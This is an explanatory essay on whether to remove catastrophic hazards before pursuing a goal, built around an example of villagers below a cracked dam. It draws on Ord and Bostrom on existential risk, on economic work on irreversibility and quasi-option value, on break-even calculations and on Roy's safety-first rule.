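# Removing Catastrophic Hazards Before Pursuing a Positive Goal

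## The question, the argument and the terms

People, firms, states and humanity as a whole pursue their goals while facing dangers that could ruin them. Sometimes it makes sense to start on the goal and live with the danger, and sometimes to deal with the danger first. The choice concerns timing as much as safety, because removing a danger takes years, the goal may lose value in the meantime, and the removal can go wrong. Philosophers who study threats to humanity's whole future have defended the strongest version of the case for removing the danger first, but a much smaller example has the same structure.

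Suppose a village wants to farm a valley that lies below an old, cracked dam. The dam could burst in any year, and the flood would strip the valley floor down to rock, so nobody could ever farm there again. The villagers know how to drain the reservoir, but it would take ten years, and cutting the outlet could make the dam collapse. With each year that passes, fewer of their stored seeds will grow. Neighbours upstream, who also want water, may build another dam once the old one is empty. Should the villagers drain the reservoir before they plant?

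A *hazard* is a feature of the environment that could cause a catastrophe, such as the cracked dam. A *catastrophe* is an event that ends the pursuit of the goal or permanently removes most of its value. A flood that washed away the valley's soil would be a catastrophe even if it killed no one and nobody had planted yet, but a flood that only destroyed one season's barley would not. *Cleanup* is any work that removes hazards or lowers the chance that they strike, such as draining the reservoir or shoring up the wall. A *cleanup-first plan* completes the cleanup before pursuing the positive goal. For the villagers, that means ten years without a harvest from the valley.

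The *hazard rate* is the chance per year that a catastrophe strikes, given that none has struck yet. If the rate h stays constant, the chance of a catastrophe within t years is 1 − (1 − h)^t. For the dam, an illustrative rate of 2% gives about an 18% chance of a flood within ten years and 64% within fifty.

That growing total is a *state risk*, a risk that accumulates for as long as one stays in a vulnerable condition. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism site EA Forum, gives asteroids as the standard case: without deflection, an impact by 2030 is more likely than an impact by 2029. A *transition risk* is the one-off risk of the step that leads out of the condition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who seems to have originated the distinction, calls it step risk. It arises only when the transition begins, and it generally does not grow with the time the transition takes.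 In the valley, it is the risk of cutting the outlet. State risk is a reason to hurry, but transition risk by itself favours neither speed nor delay, because waiting helps only if more time would make the step safer.

Engineers in Peru faced both risks. In December 1941, a lake above the city of Huaraz broke through its moraine, the bank of rubble that a glacier leaves behind. The flood killed 6,000 people according to the University of Oslo, or 5,000 according to *Disasters, Development, and Glacial Lake Control in Twentieth-Century Peru*. Peru then set up a commission to lower the dangerous lakes of the Cordillera Blanca and strengthen their outlets. On 20 October 1950, during work to lower Laguna Jancarurish, part of the glacier collapsed into the lake, and the wave burst the moraine. The University of Oslo puts the death toll at about 500, while the chapter on Peruvian lake control puts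 it at 200. The flood also destroyed a hydroelectric plant, the highway and part of a railway, according to the US Geological Survey. The timing suggests that the lowering may have caused the disaster but doesn't prove it, since an ice avalanche had also caused the Chavín flood of 1945.

### Caution, insurance and doing both at once

A cleanup-first plan requires action to remove the hazard, so it differs from mere caution, though the two are easy to confuse. Villagers who stay out of the valley and leave the dam alone keep themselves dry, but the hazard rate remains at 2%, and after fifty years the soil is more likely gone than not. They have delayed using the valley without making it any safer. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), makes the point with a rocket in midair. A rocket is fairly safe on the launch pad and safe again in space. If it burns just enough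 fuel to hover, it only postpones a crash, so it is better to burn fuel faster for a while and reach space.

Insurance also leaves the hazard in place and pays out after it strikes. That works where the payment can replace the loss. If a neighbouring district guaranteed the villagers an equally good valley after a flood, the flood would no longer be a catastrophe in the sense defined here, and most of the case for draining first would disappear. But no policy can compensate for a loss that also destroys the policyholder. Learning from failure doesn't work for such a loss either. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, told Fitch in an interview that humanity has done well by trial and error, but that after an existential catastrophe there is no next time to apply the lesson.

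The villagers could also clean up while pursuing the goal, with half of them working on the outlet and half ploughing. If ploughing neither slowed the draining nor added to the danger, this would be better than waiting, because the village would be just as safe and would gain ten years of harvests. A cleanup-first plan therefore needs a reason why the two activities interfere with each other. For example, the village might have too few people for both, or irrigation ditches might weaken the ground under the wall.

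### Ord's version, for humanity

In the best-known cleanup-first plan, the agent is humanity. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom's definition is similar but refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", so it would not be a catastrophe merely for our descendants to stop being *Homo sapiens*. In a 2019 talk, Ord described three ways humanity could lose its potential: extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a world locked under a self-perpetuating totalitarian regime.

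*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) compares definitions of how large a loss must be to count as an existential catastrophe. Defining it as extinction alone does not work, because humanity must die out eventually and because some outcomes that leave people alive seem about as bad as dying out early. If the definition instead counted the value an event in fact destroys, nobody living under a new world dictatorship could be certain that its arrival had been an existential catastrophe, since it might still fall. Greaves leans towards a definition based on expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. On this definition, an event qualifies if it would lower the expected value of humanity's future by a large fraction of what immediate, painless extinction would take away. She regards 90% as a possible cut-off and 50% as reasonable too.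 The word "most" in the definition of catastrophe used for the valley leaves the cut-off similarly vague, probably harmlessly.

She also distinguishes bad news from bad events. If the villagers discovered that salt had ruined their soil a century ago, their expectations would collapse, but the discovery itself would not harm the valley. They would lose only their hope, and no cleanup could have prevented that.

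Ord puts the total existential risk of the coming century at about one in six, mostly from engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence and dangers nobody has thought of yet. Spread evenly over the century, that is a hazard rate of roughly 0.18% a year, at which humanity would have a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries. Ord stresses that the figure is a judgement. A reviewer of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that a reader more sceptical about unprecedented events could put the risk nearer one in a thousand, which would cut the hazard rate by a factor of more than 150.

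*Existential security* is Ord's term for a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. The EA Forum post *What is existential security* explains that the yearly risk need not be zero, but it must either keep falling or be extremely low and roughly stable, because even a tiny constant risk makes catastrophe practically certain given enough time. Ord gives the example of a constant risk of one in a million per century, which would give humanity about a million centuries on average. If the risk started at that level but was 1% lower each century than in the last, the total risk over all future centuries would be no more than one in ten thousand.

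Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) states the position most plainly. He writes that humanity first needs to reach existential security, and adds, "This is the task of our time. The rest can wait." The rest is most of the reflection on what humanity's full potential would be, and then achieving it. He does not mean that everyone should drop everything else. He thinks it would do no harm to begin the reflection now, and he told an audience in 2019 that he gives some of his own income to global health organisations and favours a portfolio of causes. His claim is about priority for humanity as a whole, so it is less demanding than a strict cleanup-first plan and leaves room for a good deal of other work in the meantime.

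### The argument in seven premises

The reasoning behind such a plan has the same structure for a village and for a species. It rests on seven premises and the expected-value rule, which says that an agent should prefer the plan that can be expected to yield more of what it wants. For humanity, Bostrom offers a simpler rule of thumb, "maxipok", under which anyone acting out of impersonal concern should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. The expected-value rule has critics, especially in cases where a tiny probability is multiplied by an enormous stake, and the Notre Dame reviewer counts that problem among those that philosophers need to work on now.

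Only the strong conclusion, that the villagers should finish draining the reservoir before they plant, needs all seven premises. If a premise fails, they might still do better to drain the reservoir halfway, or to drain and plant together, than to plant at once.

1. *The loss would be irreversible.* An irreversible action is one after which some earlier state can no longer be reached, or only at prohibitive cost, and the same test applies to floods. If the villagers could cart in new soil within a couple of years, they could plant now and repair the damage later. This premise concerns the kind of loss and is silent on its likelihood.

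2. *The goal's value accrues over a period long compared with the cleanup.* Ten years of draining is 2% of the time if the valley can feed the village for five centuries. If a planned road will bury the fields in fifteen years, the draining uses up two thirds of it. For humanity the ratio could be extreme, and Bostrom calls even a delay of several million years "brief" beside the future he has in mind.

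3. *Waiting costs less than the cleanup saves.* The *shrinkage rate* is the fraction of the attainable value that the agent loses for each year it waits. If ageing seed and lost harvests came to 1% a year, a ten-year wait would cost a little under 10%. On the other side of the account, it would be a mistake to credit the draining with the whole flood risk. The dam can still burst while the work goes on, so unless the falling water makes it safer along the way, the saving begins only in the eleventh year. Bostrom's argument from astronomical waste makes this comparison at the largest scale, between delay and the loss of everything.

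4. *The cleanup carries less risk than it removes.* Suppose the draining has a 5% chance of causing the flood. Against a state risk of 64% over fifty years, that is a bargain. With a sounder dam, at a hazard rate of 0.05% a year, the state risk over fifty years would be about 2.5%, and the engineers would be the greater danger. *Democratising Risk* has the term "response risk" for the possibility that measures against existential risk do net harm.

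5. *The hazards stay removed.* If the neighbours build a new dam as soon as the old one is gone, the villagers have bought a pause, and if they must drain a reservoir every generation, the cleanup never ends and the planting never starts. Ord includes permanence in the task itself. In a passage quoted in *Ord on the precipice that faces us*, he wants humanity to become a society that will never again pose such risks to itself, and in his talk he asks for norms and institutions to that end.

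6. *The agent can remove the hazards without conflict or wrongdoing that outweighs the gain.* The neighbours may own the dam or drink from the reservoir. Draining it could wrong them, and they could fight back. The premise allows for some friction, as long as the gain in safety is worth it. Bostrom, for all his insistence on acting before disaster strikes, warns that speculative talk of risk could serve as an excuse for aggression, for oppressive security bureaucracies or for cutting back civil liberties.

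7. *The goal can wait without being decided by the cleanup.* The valley must still be there to farm after ten years, and the villagers must still be free to choose how to farm it. If the foreman of the works ends the decade in command of the village, he may have settled who gets which field before anyone discussed it. There is a difficulty in the other direction too, because an agent needs some idea of its goal to know which losses would be catastrophic. The Notre Dame reviewer argues on these grounds that part of ethics cannot wait for safety, since ethical views differ on how bad extinction would be compared with a permanent dystopia. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* opposes the idea that people who care most about the long-run future should work solely on existential risk.

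## What makes an action irreversible

The argument's first premise, that the loss would be irreversible, is hard to apply. A rich enough village could replace its lost soil, but it could not recover the ten years spent draining the reservoir. Telling which of these losses matter requires a way to describe what an agent can still do at a given moment.

### The reachable set

The *reachable set* of a state is the set of all states an agent can still bring about from it. Today the villagers can reach a valley planted with barley, a valley of orchards, a drained reservoir or a full one. After a flood that leaves only bare rock, they can change only where people are on it. In the strict sense, an action is irreversible if the agent's starting state is not in the reachable set of the state where it ends up.

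In a fixed world, where the rules about which states can lead to which never change, the reachable set never grows. The proof takes two lines:

- Suppose an agent can get from state A to state B, and from B to state C.
- Then it can get from A to C by way of B, so everything in B's reachable set was already in A's.

Suppose an action takes an agent from state A to state B. Any state the agent can reach from B could also be reached from A by going through B, so the set of reachable states can't grow. The value of the best reachable state therefore can't rise, although it may stay the same for a long time. The set stays the same if the agent can get back to A, and otherwise loses at least A. So a strictly irreversible action is exactly one that shrinks the reachable set, which is why some designers of artificial agents have tried to penalise such shrinkage as a side effect.

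A state is reachable here if there is some chance of getting to it. The villagers already have some chance of farming the valley safely for five centuries, because the dam might hold. Draining the reservoir therefore adds no states to their reachable set, but it raises their chance of reaching the ones they want. If the set contained only states the villagers could be sure of reaching, draining the reservoir could enlarge it, because they could then count on dry fields, which they can't do now. Whether a cleanup is worthwhile also depends on probabilities and values, so counting reachable states can't settle it.

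Whether an action is irreversible also depends on how finely one describes the states. If the description included the date, every action would be irreversible, because a past date never recurs. Eating an apple is reversible if any other apple can replace it, but not if that particular apple matters. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, points out that a forest that regrows on cleared farmland may look just like the lost one but differ from it ecologically. The new forest is enough for someone who wants timber and shade, but not for someone who wanted a particular beetle that hasn't returned. A sensible description includes only the differences that matter to the agent's goal.

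### Why waiting can be irreversible

Waiting can be irreversible too, even though it seems to leave every option open. The world changes while the agent does nothing, and the state after a year of waiting is one the agent could already reach from today. By the two-line proof, the reachable set may lose states during that year but cannot gain any. If the last viable seed of a barley variety dies in the sixth year of draining, that barley can no longer be grown, just as if someone had burnt the sack of seed.

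Leaving a sewage treatment plant unbuilt can be an irreversible choice. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) describes what happens when authorities cut off the sewage that has been feeding a lake's algae. The nutrients remain in the algae, which sink and recycle them, so the lake has more algae than it had at the same nutrient concentration while pollution was rising. Trout recover even more slowly. They may return after many years if the authorities step in early, though perhaps not in full. If the authorities step in late, another species may have taken their place, and then clean water won't bring the trout back.

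The proof is consistent with learning and invention, even though they seem to make new states reachable. Suppose that, a year after the flood, a villager discovers how to make soil from crushed rock and manure. The village can now farm the valley again, which nobody thought possible. In a fixed world, that state was reachable all along, through the experiments that led to the discovery. The discovery only added to the states that the villagers knew how to reach. If a stranger instead brings the technique from a country that the villagers' description of the world left out, then the world they described was not fixed, and the proof doesn't apply to it.

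In practice, agents plan with what they know, so the growth of that list matters a great deal. Delay alone adds nothing to it, so waiting is justified only if something useful arrives in the meantime, such as a better tool, a lower price or an answer to an open question, and is worth more than whatever disappears.

### Too expensive to undo

Few decisions depend on the strict sense alone. An action is irreversible in the economic sense if undoing it would cost more than returning to the earlier state is worth. If carting in new soil would cost more than all the harvests the valley could ever yield, the villagers won't do it, and the soil is as lost to them as if it couldn't be replaced.

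Neither sense implies the other, as Fisher and Hanemann show with two examples from the same lake. The owners of a steel mill on the shore could later turn it into a bowling alley that doesn't pollute, so the decision to build the mill is physically reversible, but reversing it may never be worthwhile. The lake's trout may die out, yet the lake may still be well worth cleaning if the trout matter little compared with the other reasons to clean it. The extinction is final, but the decision to let pollution continue can still be revised. The test for a policy, they argue, is whether current policymakers expect that reversal could ever be worthwhile. That expectation depends on values as well as biology, and it can turn out to be wrong.

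### Quasi-option value

Irreversibility has a further effect on decisions when the agent expects to know more later. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed this effect in 1974 for the development of wild land, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis that year. Michael Hanemann later clarified the model's form and interpretation. The version in Fisher and Hanemann's *Option Value* (1989) has two periods. Development in either period is permanent, and the future benefits are uncertain at first but become known before the second period, whether or not anyone has developed the land.

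*Quasi-option value* is the extra value of holding off on an irreversible action when one expects to learn something relevant. Suppose developing a site brings 3 now and 8 later. An owner who waits forgoes the 3 but can still develop the site later for the 8. If the owner never develops the site, it brings nothing now and either 20 or 0 later, with equal chances, depending perhaps on whether a plant that grows there turns out to have a medical use.

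| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 3 + 8 | 11 |
| Preserve now, learn nothing, then choose | the larger of 10 and 8 | 10 |
| Preserve now, learn the site's value, then choose | half of 20 plus half of 8 | 14 |

An owner who ignores the prospect of learning compares 11 with 10 and develops. An owner who takes it into account compares 11 with 14 and waits. The quasi-option value is the difference between preserving with and without learning, 14 − 10 = 4. In general it is

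E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]),

where P and D are the later benefits of preservation and development and E stands for the expected value. It can't be negative, because an owner who learns the answer is always free to ignore it.

Without learning, developing now is worthwhile if first-period income exceeds 2. With learning, it must exceed 6, which raises the threshold by the same 4. *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) explains such a threshold as expected regret. Half the time, the site proves to be worth 20 but the early developer has only 8, a loss of 12 that he would undo if he could. The expected regret is therefore 6, which is more than the first-period income of 3.

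The example also shows how high a restoration cost must be to count as "prohibitive". Suppose the developer can fully restore the site later at a cost of r. If restoration were free, developing now would be worth 3 + 14 = 17, and there would be no reason to wait. Each unit of r lowers that value by half a unit, since the developer restores the site only if it proves valuable. At r = 6, developing now and waiting are worth the same. At r = 12 or more, the developer would never restore the site, and development is irreversible in the economic sense. Between 6 and 12, the developer would restore a valuable site but would still have done better to wait, so the argument for waiting requires only that restoration be expensive enough, not that it be impossible.

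In dollar terms, the effect can be large or modest. Fisher and Hanemann apply the model to a mountainous tract in Jalisco, Mexico, where a perennial wild relative of corn was discovered. They took supply and demand from estimates for the American corn market, and assumed a 25% chance that preserving the tract would bring any future benefit and a 90% chance that developing it would. Expected future benefits were $0.76 billion for preservation and $3.11 billion for development. Even so, the quasi-option value was $328 million, and early development made sense only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that.

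Actual estimates are scarce. According to the OECD chapter, a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that ordinary questions, such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world, mattered considerably more. At Clear Lake in Iowa, by contrast, researchers asked how much less people would pay for cleaner water now if that meant giving up a year to learn what it was worth to them. The discount was more than 75% of what they would pay on average, though the sample had only 158 people. The basic model is also limited because it treats the choice as all-or-nothing. Hanemann notes in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) that some of his conclusions need modification when an owner can develop part of a site.

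### A different option value in finance

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) popularized a similar idea among economists who study firms. A firm can build a factory today or wait to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the firm's expected payoff when it can invest now or later, minus its expected payoff when it must invest now or never.

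By this measure, the option to postpone developing the site is worth 3. An owner who is free to wait can expect 14, while one who must choose now or never would develop and get 11. The quasi-option value was 4 because it compared waiting and learning with waiting without learning, which brings only 10.

The two values are easy to confuse. Fisher (1997) tried to prove that they were equivalent in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in his proof and split Dixit and Pindyck's value into the quasi-option value and the gain or loss from postponing without learning anything. For the site, the quasi-option value is 4 and the second part is 10 − 11 = −1, so Dixit and Pindyck's value is 4 − 1 = 3. The OECD chapter defines quasi-option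 value differently, as the gain over the better of the two immediate commitments, which would also give 3 here.

The quasi-option value and Dixit and Pindyck's value lead to the same decision if used correctly. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows how a careless comparison goes wrong. In one example, a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or 0 with equal chances, so investing at once has an expected net value of 1. Suppose that a benefit one period later counts for 90% as much. An investor who waits and goes ahead only on good news can then expect 0.9 × ½ × 3 = 1.35, so waiting is better. The quasi-option value is only 0.45, however, and an investor who compared that with 1 would go ahead at once. That comparison leaves out the other 0.9, which Traeger calls the simple option value, the value of being able to carry out the project later even without news. Dixit and Pindyck's value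 is 0.35, and waiting is better whenever it is positive. If later benefits counted for less than two thirds as much, investing at once would be better on either measure.

### When the cleanup is the irreversible step

In the example of the site, the cautious choice is to wait. Henry called the underlying result the irreversibility effect. When better information is coming, a decision-maker should commit less to the irreversible action. A cleanup can also be irreversible, because it uses money and labour that cannot be recovered and may destroy something useful. If the villagers cut through the dam and the wall turns out to have been sound, they will have lost ten years and the reservoir. The prospect of learning therefore does not always favour removing hazards early, even though a catastrophe is the most irreversible thing that could happen.

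*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) compares two opposing effects of irreversibility on pollution policy. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less today, in case the pollution does permanent harm. It may also want to invest less in pollution control, in case the equipment proves to be a waste.

Whether a policy's unrecoverable cost outweighs the lasting damage from delaying it can depend on how fast a pollutant decays. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, imagines a policy that ends all emissions of a pollutant at an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. Each ton of the pollutant causes $20 of damage a year now, and in ten years this will change permanently to either $10 or $30. By a standard cost-benefit analysis, adopting the policy now gives a net gain of $0.5 billion. But waiting ten years saves an expected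 $1.330 billion in policy costs and adds only $1.243 billion in damage, so it is better to wait. This result assumes that 2% of the pollutant decays each year. If only 1% does, the damage from waiting rises to $1.492 billion, and it is better to act now.

In Pindyck's model, making the bad case worse without changing the average damage strengthens the case for waiting, which seems counterintuitive. If the future damage per ton will be either $0 or $40, the policy would still go ahead after bad news, and waiting avoids spending $2 billion when the damage turns out to be nil. This result shouldn't carry over directly to catastrophes, because in his two-period model damage rises in proportion to the stock of pollutant, and nothing can happen during the ten years that would make a later policy useless.

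Economists dispute the direction of the irreversibility effect in climate policy. In 1980 Larry Epstein derived one set of conditions that guarantees the effect and another that guarantees its opposite. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither set. When they added uncertainty and learning to an empirical model, the prospect of better information justified cutting emissions less now, for most of the values they tried. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, in *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*, reply with a more general definition, under which the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised. So a harm's irreversibility does not by itself show that one should act against it sooner.

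Suppose, for example, that a hazard is real with probability one half, and that a real hazard will eventually strike unless someone removes it. A strike destroys 100 units of value. A cleanup uses up 5 units, takes no time and always works. If the agent waits one period, it will learn whether the hazard is real, but a real hazard strikes during that period with probability q.

Cleaning up now costs 5. If the agent waits, there is a one-half chance that the hazard is harmless and the cost is nothing. Otherwise the agent loses 100 with probability q and pays for the cleanup with probability 1 − q. The expected cost of waiting is

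½ × [100q + 5(1 − q)] = 2.5 + 47.5q.

This is below 5 only if q is below 2.5/47.5, or about 5.3%. The quasi-option value of delaying the cleanup is 2.5, which is the chance that the hazard is harmless multiplied by the cost of removing it. The 47.5q is the expected loss from waiting to find out. If the agent learned nothing during the period, there would be no benefit to offset this loss, and waiting would always be worse.

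In general, if the hazard is real with probability p, the cleanup costs c and a strike costs L, it pays to wait only if q is below c(1 − p) / [p(L − c)]. The threshold varies widely:

| Chance that the hazard is real | Cost of cleanup | Cost of a strike | Waiting is better if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 100 | 5.3% |
| 10% | 5 | 100 | 47% |
| 90% | 5 | 100 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
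| 50% | 15 | 100 | 18% |

The last row covers a cleanup that destroys something useful, such as a fishery in the reservoir worth 10, on top of the 5 for the work. If the stake were as large as the one Bostrom has in mind, almost any risk of a strike would be too high to justify waiting, unless the hazard were very unlikely to be real. This conclusion assumes that the cleanup is safe and immediate. If the cleanup takes ten years, the decision also depends on the break-even time, which is the longest a cleanup can take and still be worth finishing before the agent turns to its goal.

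Only the unrecoverable part of the cost gives a reason to wait. Pindyck considers policies that a government can partly reverse, recovering some of what it spent, and cleanup can be treated the same way. If the agent could recover half the cost of an unnecessary cleanup, the threshold would fall from 5.3% to 2.6%. If it could recover the full cost, cleaning up at once would be better at any positive q. The villagers might therefore do well to lower the water through a gate they can shut again, and leave the wall standing until they know whether it is sound.

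It also matters when the chance to act runs out. Fisher and Hanemann call a period critical if, once it passes without action, acting later could never be worthwhile, whatever the decision-maker learns. In a critical period, the prospect of learning always strengthens the case for acting, because someone who had missed the chance couldn't use the new information. If the irreversible harm sets in only after a delay, some information arrives while there is still time to use it, so the prospect of learning could strengthen or weaken the case for acting early. Fisher and Hanemann suspect that it will usually strengthen the case even then, but think this should be settled case by case.

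All these calculations assume that the information arrives regardless of what the agent does. But the agent often learns from its own actions, and Fisher and Hanemann note that this can change whether it is better to clean up early or wait. If the main uncertainty is about what happens when the hazard stays in place, leaving it alone may be informative, which weakens the case for an early cleanup. If the uncertainty is about the cleanup itself, the agent learns by starting the work. For example, villagers who lower the reservoir by a metre and watch the cracks will learn something about the wall that they might not learn from ten years of studying it from the bank.

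## When removing hazards first pays

The last calculation assumed that the cleanup takes no time. But draining the reservoir takes ten years, and the dam can burst in any of them, so the villagers need to calculate the break-even time. The formula below is an illustration for the valley, not a published result, and its numbers are invented.

### The break-even time

Suppose that farming the valley brings one unit of value a year until a catastrophe ends it. The hazard rate is h before the cleanup and k after it. Later harvests count for less, at a *discount rate* r. The attainable value shrinks at rate s until the villagers begin farming. The cleanup takes T years and has a one-off risk q of causing the catastrophe. If the rates act continuously, the chance of surviving t years at hazard rate h is e^(−ht), which is close to the earlier (1 − h)^t when rates are small.

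If the villagers plant at once, the harvest t years from now comes in with probability e^(−ht) and counts for e^(−rt). Adding up all future harvests gives

1 / (r + h).

If they clean first, they harvest nothing for T years. They reach the end of the work with probability (1 − q)e^(−hT), and by then discounting and shrinkage have reduced the value of what remains by the factor e^(−(r+s)T). From that point on, the harvests are worth 1/(r + k). The whole plan is therefore worth

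(1 − q)e^(−(r+h+s)T) / (r + k).

Cleaning first is better if the second amount exceeds the first. Taking logarithms gives

T < [ln((r + h)/(r + k)) + ln(1 − q)] / (r + h + s).

The first logarithm measures the value of the extra safety. The second is zero or negative and accounts for the risk of the work. The denominator sums everything that a year of waiting uses up.

Suppose a somewhat sounder dam than before has a hazard rate of 1% a year, which draining would cut to 0.1%. With the other terms at zero, the break-even time is ln(10)/0.01, or about 230 years, so a ten-year cleanup is clearly worthwhile. At a discount rate of 3%, the break-even time falls to about 6.4 years, so the same cleanup is no longer worthwhile.

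| Discount rate | Shrinkage rate | One-off risk | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 230 years |
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 225 years |
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 115 years |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 30 years |
| 3% | 0 | 0 | 6.4 years |
| 3% | 0 | 5% | 5.1 years |
| 3% | 1% | 0 | 5.1 years |

The discount rate has such a large effect because most of the benefit of draining comes in later centuries, and discounting makes benefits that distant almost worthless. At 3%, even a cleanup that removed the hazard completely would have a break-even time of only 7.2 years. The ten-year cleanup is worthwhile only if the discount rate is below about 2.2%.

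Whether to discount depends on the goal. Villagers who owe money at 3% interest have a good reason to prefer early harvests. Bostrom (2003) observes in *Astronomical Waste* that utilitarians commonly regard discounting as inappropriate for moral goods, since a life is not worth less for being lived later. In either case, r should exclude the chance that the dam bursts, because h already covers it. The shrinkage rate is an empirical matter and varies widely between goals.

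A more dangerous dam strengthens the case for draining first only up to a point. At a 3% discount rate, and if draining still cuts the hazard to 0.1%, the break-even time rises from 6.4 years at a hazard rate of 1% to 9.6 years at 2% and 11.9 years at 5%, then falls to 8.7 years at 20%. A ten-year cleanup is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard rate is between about 2.2% and 14%. Below that range, there is too little danger to justify the work. If the rate is higher, the dam will probably burst before the cleanup is finished, so the villagers would do better to take what harvests they can.

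Without discounting, the formula can favour plans that will probably fail. Suppose the draining took 200 years. The village would have only a 14% chance of surviving to harvest anything, but if it did, enough harvests would follow to give the plan an expected value of 135, compared with 100 for planting at once. Some people will see that as a reason to doubt the expected-value rule. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Paul Samuelson considers the alternative of choosing whichever option is more likely to leave you better off. Under that rule, the villagers would plant at once. Samuelson finds the rule only superficially attractive, and he points out that someone who maximises expected utility cannot in general also maximise the probability of a gain.

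Most cleanups also come in stages, and the formula applies to each stage separately. Suppose the first two years of draining would cut the hazard rate from 1% to 0.3%, and the next eight would cut it to 0.1%. At a 3% discount rate, the break-even time is 4.8 years for the first stage and 1.9 years for the second, so only the first is short enough to be worth doing. Draining for two years and then planting is worth 28, compared with 25 for planting at once and 22.9 for finishing the whole cleanup first, so a village that considered only the complete cleanup would reject it and miss the best plan.

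### Working on both at once

The villagers could also put half their people on the draining and half in the fields. Suppose the draining then takes twenty years instead of ten, and the fields yield half a harvest a year until it is done. The three policies compare as follows, with a hazard rate of 1% before the draining is done and 0.1% after, and no discounting.

| Policy | Value during the cleanup | Value afterwards | Total |
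|---|---|---|---|
| Never clean | none | none | 100 |
| Split effort equally | 9 | 819 | 828 |
| Clean first | 0 | 905 | 905 |

The split brings in about nine harvests early and loses about 86 later, because the village spends ten more years under the old dam. (The 100 for never cleaning is simply all the harvests the village can expect before the flood.)

Under these assumptions, splitting workers between draining and farming is never the best policy, whatever the discount rate. If a day of draining is worth more than a day of farming today, it will be worth even more tomorrow, when the safe years are a day closer. So if a village should start draining, it should put everyone on it until the work is finished. For the same reason, farming for a few decades and then draining is not the best policy either, unless draining would become easier or safer in the meantime.

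The result holds only if draining and farming compete for the same people. If they didn't, the villagers could do both at full speed, for a total of 914. That is the highest total of any option, but it beats draining first by only about ten, because draining first gives up only ten years of harvests. Wrongly assuming that the two don't interfere could easily lose the villagers more than that.

Crowding could also favour a split. If space around the outlet is limited, half the villagers might finish draining almost as fast as all of them. But the effect would have to be strong for an equal split to be better, since half the villagers would need to finish in less than about 10.6 years, compared with ten years for everyone.

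A more practical reason to begin the goal early is that its value may shrink until work on it starts. Suppose the stored seed loses 1% of its value a year until somebody plants it. Cleaning first is then worth 819, compared with 828 from an equal split. But if a small seed plot is enough to keep the variety alive, and 5% of the villagers can tend it, the draining takes about six months longer and the total is about 901. The villagers get nearly all the benefit of an early start without assigning half their people to planting. And if the diggers need grain from the valley to avoid going hungry, some planting is part of the cleanup.

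### Goals that pay only on completion

Farming brings in something every year, but many projects bring in nothing until they are finished. Suppose archaeologists want to excavate a tomb on the valley floor. The dig takes D years. A flood during that time would destroy everything, but the finds are safe once they are out of the valley.

With r, s and q at zero, the dig succeeds with probability e^(−hD) if it starts at once. If the archaeologists wait for the draining, both the cleanup and the dig must survive, and the probability is e^(−hT−kD). Waiting is better if hT + kD is less than hD, or

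T < D(1 − k/h).

If a cleanup lowers the hazard rate from 1% to 0.1% a year, doing it first is worthwhile only if it takes less than 90% as long as the dig. A ten-year cleanup is therefore worthwhile only for digs that last more than about eleven years. A five-year dig would have a 95% chance of success if it started at once and a 90% chance if it waited for the cleanup. For a fifty-year dig, the chances would be 61% and 86%.

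Short tasks therefore rarely justify a cleanup of their own, and the other terms make the condition stricter. If the draining had a 5% chance of causing the flood, the dig would have to last about 17 years. With a 3% discount rate instead of that risk, it would have to last about 44 years. If the draining only halved the hazard, the dig would have to take at least twice as long as the draining, even with no discounting and no one-off risk.

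A series of short tasks is different because one cleanup benefits them all. With an endless supply of tombs that each took five years, the archaeologists could expect to finish about 20 before a flood if they started at once, and about 180 if they waited. But a team that considered only its own five years would still start digging. The village as a whole may therefore see the case for draining first while nobody who works in the valley does.

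### Roy's safety-first rule

The expected-value rule always lets a large enough gain outweigh a risk. Some people think that avoiding ruin should take priority over seeking gain. A. D. Roy proposed such a rule for investors in "Safety First and the Holding of Assets" (Econometrica, 1952). The investor names a disastrous level of wealth (the standard example is bankruptcy) and picks the portfolio least likely to end up below it.

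Browne notes in *The Risks and Rewards of Minimizing Shortfall Probability* that Roy's version covers a single period and relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a result can fall far from its average. If a portfolio has average return m and standard deviation σ (a measure of its spread), the chance that it returns d or less is at most (σ/(m − d))², as long as m is above d. If d is zero, an average of 10 with a standard deviation of 5 gives a limit of 25%, while an average of 16 with a standard deviation of 10 gives 39%. An investor who minimises this limit picks the first portfolio, although the second has the higher average.

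The plan with the lowest chance of disaster, which Roy's rule selects, also has the highest expected value when every plan that avoids disaster is worth the same. The tomb meets this condition if its finds are worth as much in sixty years as in ten, and if failing to recover them counts as the disaster.

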